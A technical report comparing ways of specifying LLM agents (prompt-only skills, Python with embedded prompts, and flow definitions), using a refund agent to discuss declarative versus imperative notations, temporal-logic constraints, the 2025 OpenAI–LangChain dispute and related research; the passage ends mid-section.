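# Specifying LLM agents in Python code or in flow definitions

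## What has to be specified in an LLM agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a system that calls such a model repeatedly, with tools, to carry out a task such as answering a customer or repairing software. The agent's developer has to specify how it should behave. Many developers write an ordinary program, often in Python, that contains their instructions to the model in English. Others write a flow definition, which is a document or graph that lists the agent's steps and the permitted transitions between them. A separate program, the engine, then carries out the steps. Instead of using either, a developer can write the whole procedure in English for the model to follow. The choice affects how well people and models can understand the agent, how quickly a developer can trace a fault, and what anyone can check before the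 agent runs.

### One model call

In a model call, a program sends text to the model and gets text back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first turns the text into tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words or pieces of words. The model then produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns those back into text. This report uses "prompt" for the instructions a developer writes in advance, and "context" for the full text the model receives in one call, which Bolin calls "the prompt". Besides the prompt, the context holds the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and any documents or results the program has added. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for input and output together.

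The model retains nothing between calls. If the fifth call depends on what the customer wrote before the first, the program has to supply that text again. Codex resends the whole history with each call.

Since a model only produces text, it needs tools to look up an order or move money. A tool is a function that the surrounding program offers to the model, with a name, a description and a specified format for its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its Claude documentation, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The program can refuse the request or run the function and add the result to the context of the next call. The model receives the tool's description and result, but not the function's code.

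Free text is hard for a program to act on. If the model writes three sentences about why a refund seems reasonable, the program still has to work out whether that means yes. Structured output avoids this by making the model's reply fit a schema, in which the developer lists the fields a reply must have and the values each may take. For a refund decision, the schema might have a field called `covered` that allows only "yes", "no" and "unclear". OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* mentions two cases in which the reply may not fit the schema, when the model refuses to answer for safety reasons and when the reply hits the length limit partway through. A reply that fits the schema can still be wrong, such as a "yes" for a purchase that the policy excludes.

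### From one call to a loop

An agent runs the model call in a loop. The program sends the context, and the model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Developers commonly add a second exit condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, because the loop would otherwise continue for as long as the model kept requesting tools.

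This loop contains nothing specific to refunds or any other task. In *How to think about agent frameworks*, Chase (2025) names three things a developer sets for an agent of this kind: the model, the instructions and the tools. The same few lines of code can therefore run a travel assistant or a debugger.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the loop as mathematics. At step t the agent receives an observation O_t. It combines this with its earlier memory, its last piece of reasoning Z and the feedback E from its last action:

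`M_t = μ(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})`

The model then produces new reasoning and, from that, an action:

`Z_t ~ P_θ(Z_t | M_t, O_t)`

`A_t ~ π_θ(A_t | Z_t, M_t)`

θ is the model's learned parameters, μ is the rule that updates the memory, and π is the policy that picks the action. The tilde means that the value on its left is drawn at random, so two runs with identical memories can take different actions. An instruction such as "look up the order before you pay" enters through M_t and changes the probabilities of the actions, perhaps by a lot, but no term in the formulas rules out paying first.

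### What runs next, and who decides

A refund agent for an online shop is small enough to write out in full as Python, as a flow definition, or as the goals and rules of older agent languages. The agent classifies each customer's message and passes anything other than a refund request to ordinary support. For a refund request, it looks up the order and judges whether the shop's policy covers the refund. If the amount exceeds $100, a member of staff must approve it. The agent then pays and drafts a reply. A second model call checks the draft against the decision and the policy. If the check fails, the agent redrafts, at most three times, and if the third redraft also fails, a person writes the reply. If the policy does not cover the refund, or staff turn it down, the agent pays nothing and the reply explains why. The customer may withdraw the request at any time before payment, and if they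 do, the agent must not pay.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of a nuanced decision that suits an agent better than fixed rules. Anthropic's guide points out that a program can issue the refund. Both are right, and the example is useful because it separates the decision to approve a refund from the act of issuing it.

Control flow is the order in which steps run, including their branches, loops and stopping conditions. The refund agent has a branch that depends on the amount, a loop for redrafting and a stopping condition after the third redraft. State is the set of named values that a run keeps and passes from step to step. In the refund agent, these are the order number, the amount, whether staff have approved and the number of redrafts. State and context overlap, but a program can keep the redraft count in its state for the whole run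 and never show it to the model, which doesn't need the number to write a better reply.

After every step, something has to settle what runs next. There are three candidates.

**The model.** In a prompt-only specification, the developer describes the procedure in natural language and asks the model to follow it, but no program enforces it. OpenAI recommends basing these instructions on existing support scripts and policy documents, with clear steps and conditional branches, and supplies a sample prompt that has a model turn a help-centre article into a numbered list. The loop around the model is still a program, but it contains nothing about refunds. Often the state isn't stored separately either. Unless a tool keeps the redraft count, the model has to count the failed drafts in the conversation. Codex, like other agents, replaces a long conversation with a shorter version when the context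 window fills up, and the count may then be lost.

In a **general-purpose program**, a line of Python such as `if amount > 100` sends the run to the approval step, regardless of which step the model would have selected. The program still calls the model for judgements at points the developer chose.

**An engine can run the agent from a flow definition.** The definition lists the steps as nodes and the permitted transitions as edges, and the engine keeps the state and moves along the edges. The engine is a general program, so everything specific to refunds is in the definition or in the functions and prompts its nodes refer to.

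A program or an engine that controls the agent's steps can enforce approval by guaranteeing the approval step's place in the order and the condition under which it runs. When the model controls the steps, the developer can only ask it to seek approval, without that guarantee.

The best-known classification makes the same distinction. Anthropic calls a system a workflow if models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and an agent if the model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents for open-ended tasks where the number of steps can't be predicted. OpenAI also uses "agent" only for systems in which the model controls execution. Both kinds are LLM agents in the wider sense of a system that calls a model repeatedly with tools.

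Most deployed systems mix steps fixed in advance with decisions left to the model. Chase, who writes for LangChain, says this of nearly all the production systems the company sees, but LangChain sells tools for building such mixtures. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a more independent source. It reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use, 16 of which had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One of these agents helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. It always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but works out for itself how to complete each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and then only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. The sample came partly through the researchers' own contacts. The interviews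 and survey date from April to November 2025, so the exact share may well have changed since, but only a large change would make mixtures rare.

Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 wrote their own implementation with direct calls to the model. In the accompanying survey, though, 61% of respondents with deployed agents used a framework, so the interviews alone would overstate how common custom code is.

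The refund agent's overall order is fixed, but a small agent loop could decide whether the policy covers a damaged parcel. In that loop, the model would choose to read the courier's record or ask for a photograph.

### The refund agent as a prompt

A prompt-only version needs four tools besides the model, and very little text:

```
You handle refund requests for an online shop.
1. Decide whether the message asks for a refund.
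   If it does not, pass it to ordinary support and stop.
2. Look up the order with find_order.
3. Decide whether the policy below covers the refund.
   If it does not, go to step 6 and explain why.
4. If the amount is over $100, call ask_approval.
   If staff say no, go to step 6 and explain why.
5. Pay with pay_refund.
6. Draft a reply and test it with check_reply. If it fails,
   redraft, at most three times, then hand over to a person.
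If the customer withdraws the request at any moment before
payment, stop and do not pay.
```

A new employee could work from this, and most of the time so could a current model. Coding agents have a standard file format for such texts, called a skill, which is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format, and Anthropic published it as an open standard two months later. The file opens with a few lines of YAML, a plain notation for named values, which give the skill's name and description. The instructions follow in ordinary prose. Flow definitions often use YAML too, but a skill's header contains no steps for an engine to run. At the start of a session, the context holds only the names and descriptions of the skills, at roughly a hundred tokens per skill. When a task seems to match a description, the model opens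 the file, which adds the instructions to its context.

The model may thus fail to open the file, or open it and fail to follow it. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), agents pick a skill mainly by its description, which is at most 1,024 characters long. Once a skill is picked, its text is "trusted to guide ordering, recovery, and completion" (*Formal Skill*, 2026). Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, warns that a model may read, defer or skip an instruction in a skill however firmly the author words it.

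Measurements support this warning. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 public skills from areas where following the procedure is part of getting the task right, using 33 tasks run three times each with four models. Working from SKILL.md alone, the models met an average of 26.2% to 54.0% of the applicable requirements, depending on the model. When the same skills were translated into programs that enforced the order of steps, the averages rose to between 96.4% and 100%. GPT-5 scored the runs and could see the structure of the programs as well as the record of each run, which may have inflated the scores of the translated versions.

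The translation depends on a distinction that applies to any agent. Dantanarayana and colleagues separate a skill's procedural structure (its order, branches, loops and prohibitions) from the computations that need interpretation. In a skill on medical privacy, recognising that a text contains protected health information takes judgement. Checking for a signed privacy agreement before sending that text to an outside company is a matter of order, and a program can enforce it. A workable test is whether a program could settle the point from the state alone. If it could, the point is a rule; if someone has to interpret what a text means, it is a judgement. Applied to the refund prompt, the test gives this:

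| Line | Rule | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other messages leave the procedure here | Does the message ask for a refund? |
| 2 | The lookup comes before the decision | None, if the customer gave an order number |
| 3 | No payment without a "yes" | Does the policy cover this case? |
| 4 | Above the limit, approval comes before payment | Made by staff, not by the model |
| 5 | One payment, for the amount decided | None |
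| 6 | At most three redrafts, then a person | How to word the reply; whether it passes |
| Last | No payment after a withdrawal | Has the customer withdrawn? |

Most lines contain both. Line 3 is more mixed than it looks because the policy has its own rules. A program can work out whether 30 days have passed since delivery, but it can hardly judge whether "worn once, indoors" counts as unused.

A developer can keep the prompt and still enforce some of the left-hand column. Destefanis describes hooks, which are pieces of code that a coding agent's runtime executes at fixed events, whatever the model decides. A hook that runs just before a tool call can block it, so a hook in front of `pay_refund` could stop any payment above the limit that lacks an approval. But as Dantanarayana and colleagues point out, blocking forbidden actions does not make required ones happen. For example, the hook cannot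 make the model send the customer a reply.

The withdrawal is harder to specify than the numbered steps because it has no fixed place in their order. Suppose the customer writes "never mind, I'll keep it" while `ask_approval` is waiting for a member of staff. That message reaches the model only if the surrounding program adds it to the context. If the program adds only the staff member's approval, the model will go on to step 5 and pay, correctly following its instructions given the context it has.

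## What declarative and imperative mean for an agent

Agent developers usually call a YAML file or a graph declarative and a Python program imperative. In business process modelling, the study of how organisations describe and run their procedures, a flowchart of steps counts as imperative. Each field uses "declarative" consistently, but they apply it to different properties. The word has four senses that matter for agents, and a specification can be declarative in one sense and imperative in the others.

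### Four senses of the word

In the what-not-how sense, a declarative specification states the result the developer wants and leaves the method to another program, while an imperative one spells out the method. SQL, the standard language for database queries, is the usual example. Gong (2026), in *Orchestrating Workflows with Declarative Deterministic—Probabilistic Composition*, recalls that programmers once wrote C and COBOL code to step through the data themselves. With SQL, they describe the data they want, and the database system works out how to find it.

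*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to model calls with a Python library of the same name. A developer writes a signature, which consists of input fields, output fields and an optional instruction, and the library expands it into a prompt. The string `question -> answer` is a complete signature. For the refund decision, a developer could write `message, order, policy -> covered`. The field names matter because the library builds its instructions to the model from them. In the imperative approach, the developer writes the full prompt.

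Leaving the prompts' wording open lets software improve it. DSPy's compiler takes the developer's program, some example inputs and a metric. It runs the program on the examples and adds records of successful runs to the prompts as demonstrations. In tests by Khattab and colleagues, this and DSPy's other techniques raised the scores of simple programs using GPT-3.5 from 33% to 82% on maths word problems, and from 32% to 46% on questions that need several documents. GPT-3.5 is weak by today's standards, so a current model would probably gain less.

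DSPy's documentation page *Signatures in depth* separates the task, which goes in the signature, from the call strategy, which goes in a module. The strategy includes how many calls to make and when to stop. If a developer has to rewrite the instructions every time they change the module, the instructions probably contain control flow.

Whether a specification describes "what" or "how" depends on the level at which someone reads it. The call `pay_refund(order, amount)` describes only a result, and the method for producing it is in the function's body. Almost any well-named function is declarative in this weak sense, so defining "declarative" as "what, not how" is useful only when the level is specified.

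In the data sense, a specification is declarative if it is a document or data structure in a fixed format that another program can load, inspect and change without running it. The opposite is code in a general-purpose language. In *PDL*, Vaziri, Mandel and colleagues (2024) describe a language in which every program is also a valid YAML document. They argue that this makes programs easier to transform automatically, and that a model can write them too. In *Declarative vs. Imperative*, the documentation of MASFactory, a framework for agent workflows, uses "declarative" more narrowly, to mean listing a graph's nodes and edges in one place. Adding them by successive function calls is imperative, even if the resulting graph is the same.

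In the constraint sense, a specification is declarative if it lists conditions that every run must meet, such as "never pay before approval", and allows any sequence of steps that meets them. An imperative specification lists the steps and transitions, such as "look up the order, then decide, then pay", and allows only the paths they form.

Finally, a specification can describe a state to be reached and leave the steps to whatever pursues it. In this goal sense, the opposite of declarative is a procedure. A goal for the refund agent might be that the customer has a correct reply and any refund due. Gong describes a 2023 system, LLM+P, that works from goals. A language model translates a problem into PDDL (a language for planning problems), a conventional planning program finds the steps, and the model explains the plan in English. GOAL, an older agent language, also works with goals of this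 kind.

The goal sense is close to the what-not-how sense, but a signature covers only one model call, which ends when the reply arrives. A goal may take many actions, and if they don't achieve it, the agent has to try something else.

### Why a flowchart counts as imperative

Many organisations draw their procedures in BPMN, a standard flowchart notation, or as Petri nets, a mathematical kind of flow graph. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) classes both as imperative because they describe all valid executions explicitly. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) points out that any path missing from the diagram is therefore forbidden, even without an explicit prohibition.

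Declare is a workflow system that reverses this default: "anything is possible as long as it is not explicitly forbidden" (van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg, 2009, *Declarative workflows*). The paper's example is a hospital department that treats suspected fractures. Examination comes first, an X-ray must come before surgery, fixation or a cast, and no patient gets both fixation and a cast. Staff can give medication at any stage. A flowchart would have to specify when the doctor chooses between fixation and a cast, although in practice the timing varies. In Declare, one constraint rules out having both and leaves the timing open.

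Declare's constraints are formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Its precedence constraint is:

`precedence(A, B) = (¬B) W A`

Here ¬ means "not" and W means "until", in a weak form that doesn't require A ever to happen. B must not happen before A has happened, and if A never happens, neither may B. A developer could write four of the refund agent's rules in the same logic:

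```
(¬pay_large) W approved
G (pay_large → Y (¬pay_large S approved))
G (withdrawn → ¬F pay)
G (request → F reply)
```

G means "always", F "eventually", Y "at the previous moment" and S "since". The event `pay_large` is a payment above $100, `pay` is any payment, and `approved` means that staff said yes.

The first formula, "never pay before approval", allows a run with one approval and two large payments. The second formula prevents this by requiring a new approval since the last large payment. In Declare, this constraint is called alternate precedence.

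The third formula deals with withdrawals. In a flowchart, the developer needs either an exit from every step before payment or a check just before the payment step. Anyone who later adds a second route to payment has to remember to add the check there too, whereas the formula covers both routes without changes. The formula doesn't detect the withdrawal itself, which still takes a judgement.

The first three formulas only forbid actions, like the hook in front of `pay_refund`. The fourth, which follows Declare's response template, requires one.

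Writing constraints doesn't automatically leave a process more freedom. Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025), in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, prove that a large class of flow graphs converts exactly into Declare. The graphs are workflow nets, in which steps pass tokens through places, and a step can run when every place before it holds a token. The proof covers nets that are safe, meaning that no place ever holds two tokens, and sound, meaning that every run can finish properly and every step can occur in some run. The method writes one constraint per place and needs only three kinds. Applied to a net in which the agent looks up the order, decides and pays, it gives:

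```
AtMostOne(lookup)
AlternatePrecedence(lookup, decide)
AlternatePrecedence(decide, pay)
End(pay)
```

The last line requires a run to end with payment. Only the original sequence meets all four constraints. A constraint specification allows other runs only if the developer leaves out the constraints that would exclude them.

Even an exact conversion is useful, because a tool can then report which constraint a run broke. Barbaro and colleagues derived a flow graph from 975 recorded applications for Dutch building permits and converted it into 129 constraints. Applications violated 77 of these constraints, and the tool could list the violations of each one. *Declarative versus Imperative Process Modeling Languages*, by Fahland, Luebke and colleagues, takes up the separate question of whether people find constraints or flowcharts easier to understand.

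Researchers have begun to write constraints for LLM agents as well. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a small language for rules about the order of tool calls and the state of the system. Agent-C enforces these rules while the model generates a tool call, so that the call complies. *MENTOR* (2026) uses formulas that relate a proposed call to earlier calls and their results. Its travel example has separate propositions for a call that books a train and a booking whose result confirms success. The refund agent needs the same separation, since calling `ask_approval` doesn't mean that the refund was approved. *MENTOR* can also restrict a call's inputs, such as by allowing business class only on certain routes. A comparable rule for refunds would check the amount paid against the amount approved.

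### Five hard cases

A single division into declarative and imperative does not fit some cases well, including DSPy signatures and LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents as graphs.

| Specification | What, not how? | Data, not code? | Constraints, not an order? | Goal, not a procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAML file with `if` and `while` | No | Yes | No | No |
| LangGraph graph with Python functions as nodes | No | Connections mostly; nodes no | No | No |
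| DSPy signature | Yes, for one call | Mostly | No; it contains no order | No |
| Numbered list in a prompt | Only within some steps | No | No, apart from any prohibitions | No |
| "Never pay before approval" | Yes, as to order | Depends on the notation | Yes | No |

PDL programs are written in YAML, with blocks for `if`, `for` and `repeat ... until`. Vaziri and colleagues' introductory chatbot reads a query, then calls the model and asks for another query until the user types "quit". A Python programmer would write the same loop with `while`. Vaziri and colleagues also want developers to control the exact prompts, and they criticise DSPy for taking that control away. The PDL and DSPy papers both have "declarative" in their titles, but they take opposite positions on who should word the prompt.

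Gong's language, SPL, raises the same problem. Gong calls it declarative, although it has ordered steps, a `WHILE` loop and exception handling. Gong compares this part of SPL to PL/SQL, which adds procedural control flow to SQL. The comparison is fair, and it means that an SPL workflow is a procedure.

A developer typically builds a LangGraph graph in Python with successive calls that add nodes and edges. MASFactory's documentation would class this as imperative, and Gong's comparison of frameworks also lists LangGraph as imperative. Once the graph exists, a program can list its nodes and draw its fixed connections, but it can't determine from the graph what the Python function inside a node does.

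A DSPy signature can be a short string or a Python class, and in both cases the library can read it and rewrite its instructions. Developers set the order of calls in the surrounding program, using ordinary `if` statements, loops and exceptions. Khattab and colleagues describe the result as "imperative computation graphs" that call models through "declarative modules", where "imperative" refers to the order of calls and "declarative" to the wording of each call.

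*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin et al., 2026) calls an agent declarative if the model reads skill files and chooses the workflow itself, and imperative if a state machine controls the phases. The distinction is whether the model or a program decides what runs next. The refund prompt would count as declarative under this definition, although its first six lines are an ordered procedure and only the last line, on withdrawals, is a constraint. A model that followed those six lines exactly would take the same path as a flowchart. Some single steps are declarative in the sense that they specify what to do but not how. For example, "Decide whether the policy below covers the refund" gives no method for deciding.

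The same constraint, "never pay before approval", can be written as a sentence in a prompt, as a temporal formula stored as data in a file, or as two lines of Python code at the start of `pay_refund` that raise an error if a large payment has no approval.

### The dispute of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI and LangChain argued publicly about which kind of agent framework was declarative and whether being declarative was a fault. Each company had its own framework to promote.

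Under the heading "Declarative vs non-declarative graphs", OpenAI's guide calls some frameworks declarative because developers must define "every branch, loop, and conditional" in advance, as a graph of nodes and edges. The guide grants that graphs are visually clear, but says they become cumbersome as workflows grow more dynamic and often require a specialised language. It describes OpenAI's own Agents SDK, a library of agent classes, as "code-first" and more flexible. In a line-by-line rebuttal on April 20, Chase wrote that LangGraph mixes declarative and imperative parts, and that agent classes like those in the Agents SDK are neither declarative nor imperative, just abstractions.

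OpenAI's first premise, that graph frameworks are declarative, uses the data sense of the word and is partly true. In the constraint sense it is backwards, because a process model that spells out every branch and loop is imperative. Chase's correction is accurate, since a developer declares the structure of a LangGraph graph but writes the nodes, and the rules for choosing between edges, in ordinary Python or TypeScript. LangGraph also has a second interface, the Functional API, which needs no explicit graph. LangChain's *Functional API* offers the Graph API to people who prefer "a more declarative approach", and LangChain's *Choosing between Graph and Functional APIs* says that both run on the same underlying runtime and can be combined in one application.

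OpenAI's premise that graphs become cumbersome is true for procedures with many branches. Process modellers complain of the same problem in flowcharts, and Barbaro and colleagues write that the graph gets cluttered when the possible runs vary a lot. But a Python program that covers the same cases needs the same branches. It may be shorter, though OpenAI offers no comparison in that passage. The Agents SDK avoids the clutter mainly by letting the model choose the next step, and a graph can do that too. Chase points out that the SDK's agent logic fits into an equally dynamic declarative graph. Such a graph needs one node for the model, one for the tools and a conditional edge that ends the loop, and it stays that small however many tools the agent has. So OpenAI is objecting to fixing the workflow in advance, which a developer can do in Python or in a graph.

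Both sides require developers to learn some specialised language, but in different amounts. PDL has fifteen kinds of block. Developers using LangGraph write mostly ordinary code but have to learn its graph interface, and users of the Agents SDK have to learn its classes.

The claim that the Agents SDK is code-first fits the guide's own examples poorly. In their style, a refund agent would look like this:

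```python
refund_agent = Agent(
    name="Refund agent",
    instructions="Handle refund requests under this policy: ...",
    tools=[find_order, ask_approval, pay_refund],
    handoffs=[ordinary_support],
)
```

This is valid Python, but it has no branch or loop. The developer fills in named values, much as in a configuration file, and the library runs its standard loop. The `handoffs` line lists the agents that may take over the conversation. OpenAI's guide itself says one can model such a system as a graph, with agents as nodes and handoffs as edges, so this line declares the edges. The claim does hold when a developer writes Python around the agents, for example by calling one agent, testing its structured output with `if` and then calling another.

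Chase's premise that agent classes are neither declarative nor imperative holds if the two words describe how a developer orders the steps, because the developer gives the class above no order. It fails if "declarative" means saying what to do but not how, because the developer supplies a task and some tools, and the library and the model supply the method, much as with a DSPy module. It also fails in the data sense, for the reason just given. Chase's more practical complaint, that such classes hide what text reaches the model at each step, doesn't depend on either word. Chase also wrote that the Agents SDK allows only 10% of what LangGraph allows, but gave no count to support the figure.

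Latent Space's *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph*, written at the time, describes the dispute as one between people who want the model to take control and people who want to write workflows. Chase describes OpenAI's argument in much the same way. On this reading, most of the dispute is about whether the model or the developer's workflow determines what runs next.

The companies' later decisions do little to settle the question. In October 2025, OpenAI released a visual canvas for multi-step workflows, according to the AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* page. OpenAI's *Node reference* describes these workflows as nodes and connections that control the sequence. This is the kind of graph OpenAI's guide had criticised. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the product on November 30. *Introducing AgentKit* now directs users to the Agents SDK for workflows that should continue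 as code, and to another product for uses that suit natural-language prompting. The withdrawal is weak evidence against graphs, since a company can drop a product for many reasons. LangChain came to recommend the Graph API for building new agents.

### A choice of notation and a choice of content

A developer can write the refund agent's steps in Python or in a flow definition. Both are notations for procedures, and either can contain the same lookup, branches and redrafting loop. They may differ in how easily people can read them or tools can check them, but calling one declarative doesn't show that they do.

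Whether to state constraints or goals is a separate choice. The developer can express the approval rule only through the position of a step in the procedure, or can also attach it to the payment itself. The experiment by Lim and colleagues suggests that attaching it is worthwhile. Their agents handled bank customers' requests and had to verify a customer's identity before changing any data. In the state-machine version, verification was the phase before changes. The program had to infer which phase a conversation was in, and when it got this wrong, the agent could bypass verification. The researchers then attached the same precondition to the tools that change data. Unauthorised changes fell to 0 out of 467 because the constraint no longer depended on the procedure having reached the right step, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

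Specifying a goal changes an agent more than adding a constraint does, because something has to find the steps that reach the goal. In LLM+P, a planning program finds them, and it needs a formal description of the problem. If a language model pursues the goal instead, nothing enforces the order of the steps. Any rule that must hold on every run, such as approval before a large payment, then has to be a constraint that a program enforces.

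## Python code with embedded prompts

In the Python version of the refund agent, the program fixes the order of the steps and calls the model only for judgements and wording. The developer writes the model's instructions as embedded prompts, which are strings in the code with placeholders for the details of the current case.

### The refund agent as a program

This listing leaves out the imports and the functions that connect to the shop's own systems, such as `find_order` and `pay_refund`.

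```python
class Decision(BaseModel):
    covered: Literal["yes", "no", "unclear"]
    reason: str

def ask(kind, prompt):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return TypeAdapter(kind).validate_json(call_model(prompt, kind))
        except ValidationError:
            pass
    raise NoUsableReply(prompt)

def handle(message, inbox, policy):
    if not ask(bool, f"Does this message ask for a refund? {message}"):
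        return ordinary_support(message)
    order = find_order(message)
    case = f"Policy: {policy}\nOrder: {order}\nMessage: {message}"
    decision = ask(Decision, f"Does the policy cover this refund?\n{case}")
    if decision.covered != "yes":
        outcome = f"No refund. {decision.reason}"
    elif order.amount > 100 and not ask_approval(order):
        outcome = "No refund. Staff turned the request down."
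    elif ask(bool, f"Do these messages withdraw the request? {inbox.unread()}"):
        outcome = "No refund. The customer withdrew the request."
    else:
        outcome = pay_refund(order)
    for attempt in range(4):
        reply = ask(str, f"Write to the customer. {outcome}\n{case}")
        if ask(bool, f"Does this reply fit the facts?\n{reply}\n{outcome}\n{case}"):
            return send(reply)
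    return hand_to_person(message, outcome)
```

Python runs `handle` from top to bottom for each message. In a string prefixed with `f`, Python replaces anything in braces with its current value, so `{message}` becomes the customer's text and the model receives one finished prompt.

The function `ask` turns the model's answer into a typed value. It sends the prompt and the expected type of answer to the model. Pydantic, a library that checks data against declared types, then parses the reply. For the policy question, the result is a `Decision` whose `covered` field holds one of three words. The program compares this field, an ordinary Python value, with "yes" to choose a branch.

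The payment is in the final `else`, so Python reaches it only if the policy covers the refund, staff have approved any amount above $100, and the customer has not withdrawn. The last loop runs four times to allow one draft and three redrafts.

If a reply doesn't fit the expected type, Pydantic raises an exception, and `ask` catches it and tries again. After three failures, `ask` raises its own exception, which stops `handle` at that line, so an unreadable answer to the policy question can't lead to a payment. The code that called `handle` can catch the exception and pass the case to a person.

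Retrying a model call takes a little time and money, but retrying `pay_refund` can pay the customer twice. This happens if the connection drops after the bank has accepted the payment and the payment service doesn't recognise the repeated order number.

### What Python does well and what it leaves implicit

The developer can use any library and any data structure. A date library can apply the policy's 30-day limit, and `order` can be an object straight from the shop's database. Ordinary testing tools work too. A test can replace the model with a list of fixed replies:

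```python
@patch("refunds.send")
@patch("refunds.find_order", return_value=Order(amount=140))
@patch("refunds.ask_approval", return_value=False)
@patch("refunds.pay_refund")
@patch("refunds.ask", side_effect=[
    True, Decision(covered="yes", reason="Broken"), "Sorry", True])
def test_no_payment_if_staff_refuse(ask, pay_refund, *others):
    handle("My kettle arrived broken", inbox=None, policy="")
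    pay_refund.assert_not_called()
```

This test replaces the model with preset answers that the message asks for a refund and that the policy covers it. Staff then refuse the refund, and the test fails if the program pays anyway. The test gives the same result every time, but it can't measure how often a real model would give those answers.

Several things about the agent's behaviour are hard to see in the code. The line `decision.covered != "yes"` treats "unclear" as a refusal, so a customer whose case the model marked "unclear" gets a rejection. The developer may have intended that or forgotten the third value, and Python accepts the code either way. The withdrawal check reads the inbox only once, so if the customer writes "never mind" a second later, while the model is still processing the earlier messages, the program still pays. While `ask_approval` waits for a member of staff, perhaps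 overnight, the run exists only in the memory of one process and is lost if the server restarts, unless the developer has written code to save it.

The full prompts don't appear in the file either, because Python assembles them during the run. This matters little in a program this short. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), a study of open-source projects, found that in larger programs developers often split a prompt across several variables and join the pieces only when they call the model. A tool that collected prompts from the source files therefore returned many fragments.

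It is even harder to notice what each call leaves out of the context. `handle` uses the same prompt for all four drafts of the reply, so nothing in the context shows that an earlier draft failed or why. In the prompt-only version, the failed draft would still be in the conversation.

APPL, a language that merges prompts into Python, deals with this last problem. Dong, Su and colleagues (2025), in *APPL*, give each marked function its own context. A string alone on a line does nothing in ordinary Python, but in an APPL function it joins the context, and `gen()` sends everything gathered so far to the model. The redrafting loop might look like this:

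```python
@ppl
def write_reply(case, outcome):
    case
    f"Write to the customer. {outcome}"
    for attempt in range(4):
        (reply := gen())
        objection = check(reply, outcome, case)
        if not objection:
            return reply
        f"Write it again. The problem was: {objection}"
```

Now each redraft follows the failed draft and the objection to it. When one APPL function calls another, the developer chooses the context for the called function. It can start with an empty context, which is the default, start with a copy of the caller's, share the caller's so both functions add to the same text, or resume its own from its last run. APPL also runs independent model calls in parallel and can record the replies, so a developer can repeat a run without paying for the calls again.

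Readers have to learn new rules for this Python code. In the listing above, the parenthesized expression `(reply := gen())` adds the draft to the context. A plain assignment, `reply = gen()`, would not, so the model would receive an objection to a draft missing from its context. Dong and colleagues report that APPL code is more readable than code in similar languages, but that judgement came from language models rather than people.

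### From one team's rewrite to a general argument

In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes moving from prompts to code. Larson's colleagues at Imprint posted their pull requests (proposed code changes) in a chat channel for review. Larson wanted to automatically mark those already merged, and wrote a prompt that told the model to read the last ten messages, extract the link from each, check its status on GitHub, and add the mark if the change was merged or closed. This mostly worked, but the model sometimes marked unmerged changes, which then went unreviewed.

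None of those four steps needs judgement, since GitHub stores the status as a value that a program can read. Larson's team added a setting to each workflow, `coordinator: llm` or `coordinator: script`. With `script`, a Python file controls which tools to call. It has access to everything the model had, and it can still call a model where that helps. The team still starts every workflow as a prompt, then rewrites it as a script if it proves unreliable or slow. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can almost always do the rewrite in one attempt. Larson gives no error counts, so this is one engineer's experience, but it makes sense to switch to a script after running the prompt has made the steps clear.

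In the workshop paper *LLM-as-Code* (June 2026), Qi, Zhang and colleagues argue for the switch in general. They call their approach Agentic Programming.

When a model runs the loop, it samples each next step from a probability distribution. Their example is an agent that must fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A three-line `for` loop visits every page exactly once, but a model running the loop may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early.

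**Small error rates compound.** Suppose a task has N necessary steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a flawless run is then:

`P(all steps correct) = p^N`

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, the product over 50 steps is about 0.61. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that it falls below one half at 69 steps. Qi and colleagues concede that a stronger model has a higher p, but the product still shrinks as tasks get longer.

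**Known structure belongs in the program.** If the developer knows that there are eight pages, the developer should write the loop. Qi and colleagues find that the usual remedies all leave the model in control. Structured output guarantees that the model names a valid next step, but that step may still be wrong. If the model writes a plan and a program executes it, the program also carries out the plan's mistakes. Qi and colleagues exempt exploratory work with no known structure, such as brainstorming. For work in between, the program can run a loop with a maximum number of steps and let the model choose what to do inside it.

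### Context that follows the call tree

Qi and colleagues also use the program's structure to decide what goes into the model's context. When a model runs the loop, each call usually includes the history of the whole run, so the context grows with every step. In their design, the context follows the tree of function calls instead.

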